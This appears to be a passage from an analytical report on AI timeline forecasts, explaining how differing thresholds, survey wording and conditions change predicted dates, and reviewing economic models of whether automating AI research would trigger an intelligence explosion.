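The example also assumes that the gap doesn't depend on the date of research automation. If the early date always came with the short gap and the late date with the long one, expert-level AI would arrive in 2029, 2032 or 2041. The median would then be 2032, the same as adding the median gap to the median date.

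Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts for Redwood Research fall between these cases. He uses Cotra's concept of parity. AI reaches parity in a field when an employer would do better to fire every human working in it than to go back to the AI of 2020. People may still be useful then, but AI systems as a group contribute more. Greenblatt's median estimate of the gap between parity in AI research and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is about 1.75 years, but his median dates for the two events are about 3.5 years apart. He attributes the difference to possible long delays at each stage. Part of it probably also arises because the 1.75-year estimate applies only if parity arrives before 2035, and he expects faster progress after an early arrival than after a late one.

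Adding medians can even put events in an order that few people expect. On the forecasting platform Metaculus in October 2026, the median date for the first "weakly general" AI was 3 September 2027, and the median wait from there to superintelligence was 28.1 months. Adding them puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first "general" AI, 8 November 2030. The wait is very uncertain, with a range of 8 to 117 months, so the true median for superintelligence should be later than the sum. Different people also answered the questions, with about 1,900 forecasters giving a date for general AI and only 357 estimating the wait.

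### Converting a difference in thresholds into years

If AI improves exponentially, a much more demanding threshold may be only slightly further away. The AI Futures Project published a simple model in August 2026 that shows why. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the model extrapolates the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

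months to threshold = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These give 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. In the project's full model, the required uplift is 32 in the median case. Using that figure delays the date by only three and a half months.

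Uncertainty about the current uplift changes the date far more. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey of Anthropic employees gave 4. With everything else unchanged, the forecast date for the Automated Coder is 2030 if the current uplift is 1.04, and autumn 2027 if it is 4.

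The same arithmetic explains why the choice of threshold matters less to people who expect fast progress. A threshold three doublings above another is reached 15 months later if each doubling takes five months, but three years later if each takes a year. This calculation works only when both thresholds are on the same scale. It can't be used to estimate the time between a certain level of coding uplift and a robot that can repair a roof, because no number of doublings in coding uplift produces such a robot.

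### What forecasters expected between 2024 and 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland gave medians for the Automated Coder that were two years apart. By November the project was focusing on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

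The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records, and asked them these questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires the AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical.

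AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed machine learning researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2026 | "first weakly general AI system", "devised, tested, and publicly announced" | September 2027 |
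| Metaculus | October 2026 | "first general AI system", "devised, tested, and publicly announced" | November 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder: the company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for the work | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder, same wording | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: the company would rather "rely solely on automated AI researchers" than on the best humans without AI | 2027 |
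| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | TED-AI: "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" | None given; 35–65% before 2028 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Early 2026 | Full automation of AI research: firing all humans would slow it by only about 5% | None given; about 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt, Redwood Research | Early 2026 | Parity in everything needed to build AI and win wars, including mining and manufacturing | Late 2034 |
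| Cotra, as cited by Redwood Research | Early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 |
| Cotra, as cited by Redwood Research | Early 2026 | Parity in AI production | Mid-2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI: better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
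| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Full automation of labour: machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

The best evidence about the effect of the threshold comes from forecasters who dated two events at the same time. Cotra's medians for AI research and for AI production are about two and a half years apart. Greenblatt's medians are nearly four years apart, though his wider category also includes war. On Metaculus, the forecast for general AI is a little over three years later than the one for "weakly general" AI. Moving from an early threshold to a considerably higher one therefore adds roughly two to four years to these forecasters' median dates.

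Different forecasters disagree by much more than that. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI is, if anything, easier to achieve than TED-AI, since it has to beat the 90th percentile of a profession rather than its top experts. It should therefore arrive first or at about the same time. Yet the institute's experts expect it around 2050, while Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. The difference in definitions cannot explain this gap, because it should make the institute's date the earlier one.

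Some of the disagreement could come from the conditions attached to each forecast. The institute's panellists first estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median answer was 80 percent. The 2050 date applies only if that happens. A person who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, so her unconditional median would be later than 2050. This is approximate because the 80 percent and the 2050 are medians across a panel, and perhaps no single panellist gave both. Lifland and colleagues set aside the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, which makes their dates earlier.

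The forecasts also come from different times. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a median of October 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for general AI. The median for weakly general AI slipped to June 2028 by the middle of 2026, then moved back to September 2027 by October. Its net change over the whole period was less than two months, while the median for general AI moved 21 months earlier. The gap between them shrank from four years and nine months to three years and two months. Forecasters had apparently changed their estimate of when AI would reach the lower threshold less than their estimate of how fast it would improve afterward.

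### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's move to 2027 followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said it would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 percent.

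They then extrapolated in several ways. Their full model, restricted to trajectories consistent with an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending recent progress in research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave the middle of 2028. These dates are all for the same milestone, so the spread of about 16 months comes from the choice of method alone.

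Outsiders cannot check much of the underlying evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data from their report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could have helped competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. Cotra, who now works at METR, called for far more concrete, higher-quality evidence.

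The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecast timelines should shorten but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ramez Naam objected more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI completing far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of tasks AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had assumed.

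Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not published anything as detailed, while METR's estimate was for Anthropic alone. Both findings could be right if Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, or if AI was speeding up research mainly through many short tasks. In either case, a forecast of 2027 for the whole field depends heavily on one estimate for one company, whose plausible values range from a modest speed-up to a very large one.

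### How one survey produced two dates 56 years apart

A small difference in wording in the AI Impacts surveys changes the date far more than any of the deliberate differences in threshold among the forecasters above. The organisers ask some participants about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines HLMI as the point when machines can do "every task" better and more cheaply than people. Participants must ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

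An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation better and more cheaply too. So full automation of labour, as AI Impacts defines it, should come no later than HLMI. The respondents put it decades later:

| Year of survey | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
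| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | about 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 (published 2026) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Different people answered the two questions, so this can happen without any individual being inconsistent. But both groups came from the same population of researchers, so the group asked about occupations is unlikely to have been much more sceptical by chance in survey after survey. The wording or presentation of the question must have influenced their answers.

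The organisers do not know why the difference is so large, though Portfolio reports that they think the definitions and how they framed the questions may contribute. "Every task" may bring to mind a general level of ability, while "any occupation" may make people look for the job that would be hardest for machines. Someone who thinks of a nurse or a plumber may remember obstacles that someone thinking about tasks in the abstract would miss, and so give a more careful answer. People asked about occupations may also consider laws, customs and customers' preferences, which are irrelevant to a question about what machines could do. The surveys do not show which of these happens.

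The reported date therefore depends heavily on which number is publicised. When AI Impacts summarised its 2022 survey, it gave 2059 as the date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI and explained that this excluded the answers about full automation. A newspaper that instead used the date for full automation of occupations would have told readers to expect a similar event in the 22nd century.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. These dates are ten years apart, compared with 69 years for the medians. The wording has much less effect on when respondents think automation might happen than on when they think it becomes likely. The 10 percent dates may also be more useful to someone preparing for an early arrival.

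The medians are more informative about changes over time. AI Impacts' median date for HLMI was 2061 in 2016, 45 years away, and 2042 in 2024, 18 years away. The date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and another 18 years earlier in the next survey. Under both versions of the question, researchers came to expect automation sooner, though their answers give no agreed date. Comparing answers to one question across several years is therefore informative, but a difference of five or ten years between two differently worded surveys is too small to mean anything.

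The forecast date also depends on who is surveyed. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023 and analysed 1,580 replies. The organisers think researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a possible bias in the other direction, because surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

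### A strict definition and a very low probability

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) entered *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in Open Philanthropy's essay competition on the future of AI. They set a demanding threshold, requiring AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stressed that a superhuman AI too expensive for general use would not count, nor would a cheap one with large gaps in its abilities.

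They listed ten things that all had to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Necessary step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| The cost of running AI falls below $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
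| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe economic depressions do not | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4 percent. Three of the steps, about running costs, robots and the supply of chips and electricity, have a joint probability of only 4.4 percent. They mostly concern whether AI could take over the world's work cheaply and on a large scale. Without them, and with the other estimates unchanged, the probability would be about 9 percent, so the strict definition lowers it by a factor of more than 20.

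It does not account for all of their scepticism. AI that automates AI research would not need robots or enough chips to replace the world's workforce, so the 9 percent is closer to the probability they might have given for Cotra's lower threshold. But in 2022 she thought TAI was about as likely as not by 2040. The difference between 9 and 50 percent reflects real disagreement, especially about how soon researchers would find suitable algorithms.

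Multiplying so many estimates can also exaggerate pessimism. If an estimator makes each of the ten probabilities 10 percent too low, perhaps because she underestimates how much success at one step helps with the next, the product is about 65 percent too low.

### Has the forecaster changed her mind or her definition?

When a forecaster publishes an earlier date, she may have learned something about AI or she may be forecasting a different event. A reader can tell which by writing out the old and new forecasts in full, including the threshold, any conditions, and what the date marks. For example, Cotra's 2020 dates were for the year when someone could afford to train a transformative model, whereas Metaculus asks when a developer will announce a working system. If the forecaster dated the same event both times, any change in that date is a change of mind, and the rest of the difference between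 the forecasts comes from the definition.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research before 2029 from 25 to 15 percent. In early 2026, he gave about 26 percent for full automation by the same deadline and 30 percent for parity, an easier threshold. His estimate for full automation had therefore risen by about 11 percentage points. Comparing the earlier 15 percent with the 30 percent for parity would overstate that rise by about four points.

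Even if a forecaster never dated the same event twice, the direction of the change may still help explain it. A lower threshold can by itself produce an earlier date, but an earlier date for a higher threshold must come from a change of mind or a change in the conditions. Kokotajlo's April median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028, but in November he expected the more capable Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so the new milestone cannot explain the earlier date.

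Different assumptions about the pace of development might explain some of the difference. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, and that some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. From then on, all its forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as was technically feasible. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and in November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027. The milestone and the condition were essentially the same in both forecasts, so he had changed his mind.

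His April forecast is harder to interpret because he changed a requirement as well as a date. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from tasks that take a skilled person three years to tasks that take one year. And he cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4.

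Kokotajlo brought his forecast forward by lowering the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, but he did not change the definition of an Automated Coder. AI still meets that definition when a company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI. The time horizon is only his estimate of how capable AI must be before a company would make that choice. He lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him, and he now thought AI with a given time horizon could do more than he had assumed.

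The lower requirement also explains less than half of the shift. Going from one year to three takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, they take a little over six months, or less if doublings become faster as AI improves. Most of the remaining year probably comes from Kokotajlo's estimate of a faster trend, which shortens each remaining doubling by a month and a half. Lifland's forecast supports this. He also adopted a faster trend, and his median moved by about as much, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the project attributes the lower requirement to Kokotajlo alone.

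## Would automating AI research quickly lead to everything else?

Cotra's lower threshold is "transformative" only if automating AI research soon leads to AI that can transform everything else. If AI improved only a little faster after a laboratory automated its research, the threshold would mark a change in how one industry employs people. Whether progress speeds up enough depends first on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort to find.

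### The feedback loop as an equation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, describe these effects with an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

d*S*/d*t* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

- *S* is the level of AI software, which covers algorithms, training data, prompting and everything else that improves AI apart from additional computing power.
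- *R* is research effort, and *a* is a constant.
- λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as much effort at the same time makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
- β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

Research effort combines cognitive labour, *L*, with computing power for experiments, *C*, so that *R* = *L*^α × *C*^(1−α). Once AI does all the research, *L* grows in proportion to *S*, because better software lets the same chips do more thinking. Davidson and Houlden keep *C* constant to find out what software could achieve alone. The growth rate of software is then proportional to *S*^(λα−β), which rises as software improves only if λα is greater than β. They call the ratio of the two the returns to software research:

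*r* = λα/β

*r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is 2, one doubling of effort makes software four times as good. This supplies more than enough AI labour for the next doubling, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, the same doubling of effort improves software by only about 41 percent, and progress slows.

Davidson and Houlden put *r* somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 percent. They began with the best historical data they could find, on image-recognition software, and adjusted the figure step by step:

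| What the estimate takes into account | *r* |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency of image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines with easy improvements still to find | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

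The result is sensitive to each correction. Davidson and Houlden multiplied 1.4 by 2 to get 2.8. The factor of 2 was a compromise between 1.7 from small machine learning experiments, which they trusted more, and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other corrections in proportion, the final figure would have been almost exactly 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

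Eth and Davidson (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* They argued that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. They also thought developers might get around two other obstacles, the months it takes to train a system from scratch and the cost of experiments.

### The initial jump in speed

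Cotra's simplified example requires AI research to become ten times faster, but not to keep accelerating afterwards. The value of *r* indicates only whether it would keep accelerating.

To estimate the initial jump, Davidson and Houlden imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much cognitive labour. With their median values (α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6), the faster thinking speeds up software progress by a factor of 5.5 and the extra researchers by a factor of 2.8, for a total of about 15. In interviews, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a factor of 10 when they were asked about the total effect, and 28 when they considered each source of improvement separately.

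Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easiest improvements. Even 900 times the labour may therefore fall slightly short of Cotra's tenfold case. Their scenario also leaves out any pause for people to understand what the AI has done, check that it is safe or consider legal risks.

Davidson and Houlden's median values can be used to estimate roughly how the initial jump and the feedback loop combine. AI software has recently doubled about every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to 11 days. With *r* at 1.2, the next doubling takes about 3 percent less time. Software cannot improve for ever, so the model lowers *r* with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling, here 40 doublings away. The doubling time falls to just under ten days after two and a half months, then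 lengthens again. Software doubles about 24 times in the first year. Davidson and Houlden would count that as three years of AI progress at the recent pace, since they attribute half of that progress to software.

If *r* starts at 0.8 instead, progress slows from the beginning, but software still doubles about 15 times in the first year, compared with four times a year recently. Most of the first year's gain comes from the initial jump, so automating AI research could matter a great deal even if it never set off an intelligence explosion.

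### Experiments need computers as well as researchers

The main objection is that AI researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. A reader raised it in a comment on Cotra's 2022 post, in reply to her point about fast progress on benchmarks. The reader wrote that the most impressive results came from fairly simple techniques and an enormous amount of computation, and that removing the human researchers would not have increased the amount of computation.

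Suppose that a quarter of the time in AI research goes to steps that extra labour cannot shorten, such as waiting for a model to train. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the research would be at most four times faster. The ten years of work in Cotra's example would take two and a half years instead of one.

More generally, if a share *s* of the time is fixed and AI does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

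1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible if the fixed share is more than a tenth. At exactly a tenth, everything else would have to take no time. If the fixed share is 5 percent, AI has to do the remaining work 19 times as fast.

This limit assumes that the slow steps stay as slow as they are now. AI researchers might run fewer experiments and choose them better, or learn from small experiments what people now learn from large ones. More efficient algorithms would also make each experiment use less computing power. How much these methods help depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power puts a ceiling on research effort, however much labour is available. Davidson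 and Houlden assumed that σ is 1, which gives diminishing returns but no ceiling.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at wages relative to the price of computation, and at each company's research computing power per employee. If companies respond to cheaper computation by using far more of it per employee, computation and labour are probably good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

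Their second version counts experiments of nearly full size instead of raw computation, because experiments may have to grow with the largest models to stay informative. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because a unit of computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages. Over the same period, wages made up a shrinking share of spending. In the first version, companies were moving their money to the input that was getting cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. In the second, they were spending a growing share on the input that was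 getting more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption makes the number of large experiments a company could run constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

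In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, software progress with fixed computing power can explode only if improvements become easier to find as software gets better. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which they find implausible.

Davidson and Houlden are less worried about large experiments. They point out that companies have not been able to run more experiments at the scale of their best models, because the models have grown along with computing power, yet software has kept improving. AI might also manage without a growing number of large experiments. But the number of human researchers was growing moderately each year, and nobody has observed what happens when labour grows 900-fold and the number of large experiments stays the same.

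### What if people still have to do some of the work?

The loop may be able to sustain itself without full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many tasks, some of which only people can do at first. AI can then become more capable, which means it can do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, which means the same chips do more work on the tasks it can already do.

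Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress. If it only becomes more capable, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Simpler models don't produce this result because in them enough weak researchers are equal to one strong one. Taken literally, such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

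The fourfold limit above is a special case of Tadepalli's model. Suppose that people still have to do a quarter of the tasks and that AI labour is unlimited. If no task can make up for a shortage of another, research output can rise at most fourfold, because the company can put four times as many people on each remaining task. Tadepalli instead uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, which raises the limit to about 35 times, so people would still constrain output, but much less. This does not answer the objection about experiments, because Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers.

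He estimates the returns for each kind of progress separately. As with *r*, a value above 1 means that the gains more than pay for the next round of research:

| Kind of progress | Estimated returns | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When he ran the model many times with values drawn from the uncertain ranges, 49 percent of the runs produced an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth.

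Tadepalli's efficiency figure and Davidson and Houlden's *r* are both only slightly above 1, but this agreement is weak support for either. Both rely on earlier estimates of how quickly algorithms have become more efficient, and Tadepalli notes that those estimates differ by a factor of ten.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how useful a better model has to be for the loop to sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that puts results from many benchmarks on a common scale. The loop's strength is the product of three quantities:

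1. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both appear to have tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
2. The increase in research effort from one more point on the index, which nobody has measured well.
3. The response of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency, which they estimate at 6.5 from the relationship between a model's score and its training computation.

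The product exceeds 1 only if the second quantity is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's model of February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain amounts to only about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, the engineers would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive.

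The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful use to doing much of the coding. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, so the most recent models may be closer to the threshold. They also treat the engineers' productivity as the productivity of the whole research process, although engineers' labour is only one part of it.

METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically does not contradict this, because AI can speed up research without the speedup continuing to grow. Naam reads OpenAI's data as showing that the length of real tasks AI can complete has grown more slowly than forecasts assumed, which is also evidence against a feedback loop that was already accelerating strongly by October.

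An acceleration can stop after it has begun. AI may improve some parts of model training much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. For example, if the code that runs on the chips is already at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed. After that, progress depends on the parts that AI improves less. Some algorithms are also useful only at large scale, so a company with a fixed amount of computing power might discover better methods but be unable to benefit from them.

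Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 20 others were more worried. Their paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, warns that years of AI progress could take place in months or less. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, who all signed in a personal capacity.

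Their reasoning starts from the fact that a company can copy an AI that does research. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, while full automation could add the equivalent of millions. 董静 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the paper cites central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If companies fully automated the research and the returns stayed at that level, AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

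Both conditions matter. Davidson and Houlden's last correction, for instance, lowers *r* from 1.7 to 1.2 because they expect returns to get worse. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which draws on a report by Axios, the signatories acknowledge that limited hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Their paper describes what could follow full automation, and the one by Cunningham and colleagues estimates the strength of the loop while people still do much of the work, so the two are compatible.

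### Would better AI research make AI better at other work?

In their 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will benefit the economy mainly by doing ordinary work in every industry. Research is a small part of that work. A researcher's job also draws on many different skills, so AI that could do all of it could probably do most other jobs too. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Davidson and Houlden themselves expect it to continue for at least several further tenfold improvements.

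If Erdil and Barnett are right, Cotra's lower threshold matters little in practice. AI would automate research at about the same time as other office work, and the feedback loop would fade soon afterwards.

One reply is that only AI's narrow abilities have to improve for AI research to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Writing and testing code is unusually easy to check, so AI might become extremely good at it while remaining mediocre at managing a hospital.

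But this reply also weakens Cotra's argument. If AI can accelerate its own narrow abilities without the broad ones, automating AI research may not lead to everything else. AI could produce superb software and mathematics, and new materials through computational chemistry, while progress stays slow in messier fields that depend on real-world data. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also describe how a narrow acceleration could become broad, for example if a narrow system discovered an algorithm that learns new skills from very few examples, which is the kind of discovery Cotra's argument depends on.

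Broad automation could also strengthen the research loop. When AI does more useful work, its developers earn more money and can buy more chips to train better AI. This economic loop is slower than the software loop because factories have to make the chips, but it relieves the shortage of computing power that the objection about experiments depends on. It might therefore sustain a software loop that would otherwise fade.

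### Does it matter if the world adopts AI slowly?

In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of ability, AGI included, will have sudden economic effects, because a technology changes the economy only as it spreads. Firms have to reorganise work around it, employees have to learn to use it, and governments have to write rules for it. People and institutions limit how fast this happens, however capable the technology is.

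Recent evidence about firms fits this view. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent in the next three years.

The slow view also has some support from history. Cotra, who disagrees with that view, explained the case for it to 80,000 Hours. Electricity, television, computers and the internet all changed people's lives, but none visibly raised growth in the richest economies above its usual rate of about 2 percent a year. People who expect AI to follow the same pattern have seen many predictions of a technological revolution fail, so a detailed story about AI building robots does not persuade them, even if they cannot find the mistake in it.

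Slow adoption by customers would not stop the feedback loop, however. An AI company can use its best model for its own research without selling it or waiting for hospitals and banks to change their procedures. A company far ahead of its competitors may even prefer to keep the model to itself. By the time most firms had adopted the AI of 2026, the company might have something much more capable.

The slow view also assumes that people and organisations have to do the adapting as AI spreads, but AI that can do any remote work could do much of it for them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI better than the best human experts could direct people to build robots, and that within perhaps a year or two the robots could take over the physical work needed to make more AI, including mining the raw materials, running the chip factories and repairing the machines. She was very unsure how hard this would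 be.

Such a plan would still need land, electricity and permission. According to Cunningham and colleagues, at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Another reader of Cotra's 2022 post pointed out that AI could transform the economy only if it made many decisions without human approval, and doubted that voters and officials would allow this. Governments already regulate nuclear power and human cloning strictly, and they could easily find and control the few expensive factories that make advanced chips.

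The argument about slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect a delay between the automation of AI research and faster economic growth, but a much weaker reason to expect a delay between that automation and superintelligence, which could exist in a data centre before the economy had changed much.

### How long from research automation to superintelligence?

Older estimates of this interval used little data from machine learning. According to Davidson and Houlden, Bostrom thought in 2014 that AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, though he was uncertain, and Yudkowsky allowed in 2013 for anything from seconds to years.

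Davidson and Houlden's own forecast is slower. They ran their model with many combinations of values and counted how often a given amount of progress fitted into a short time:

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
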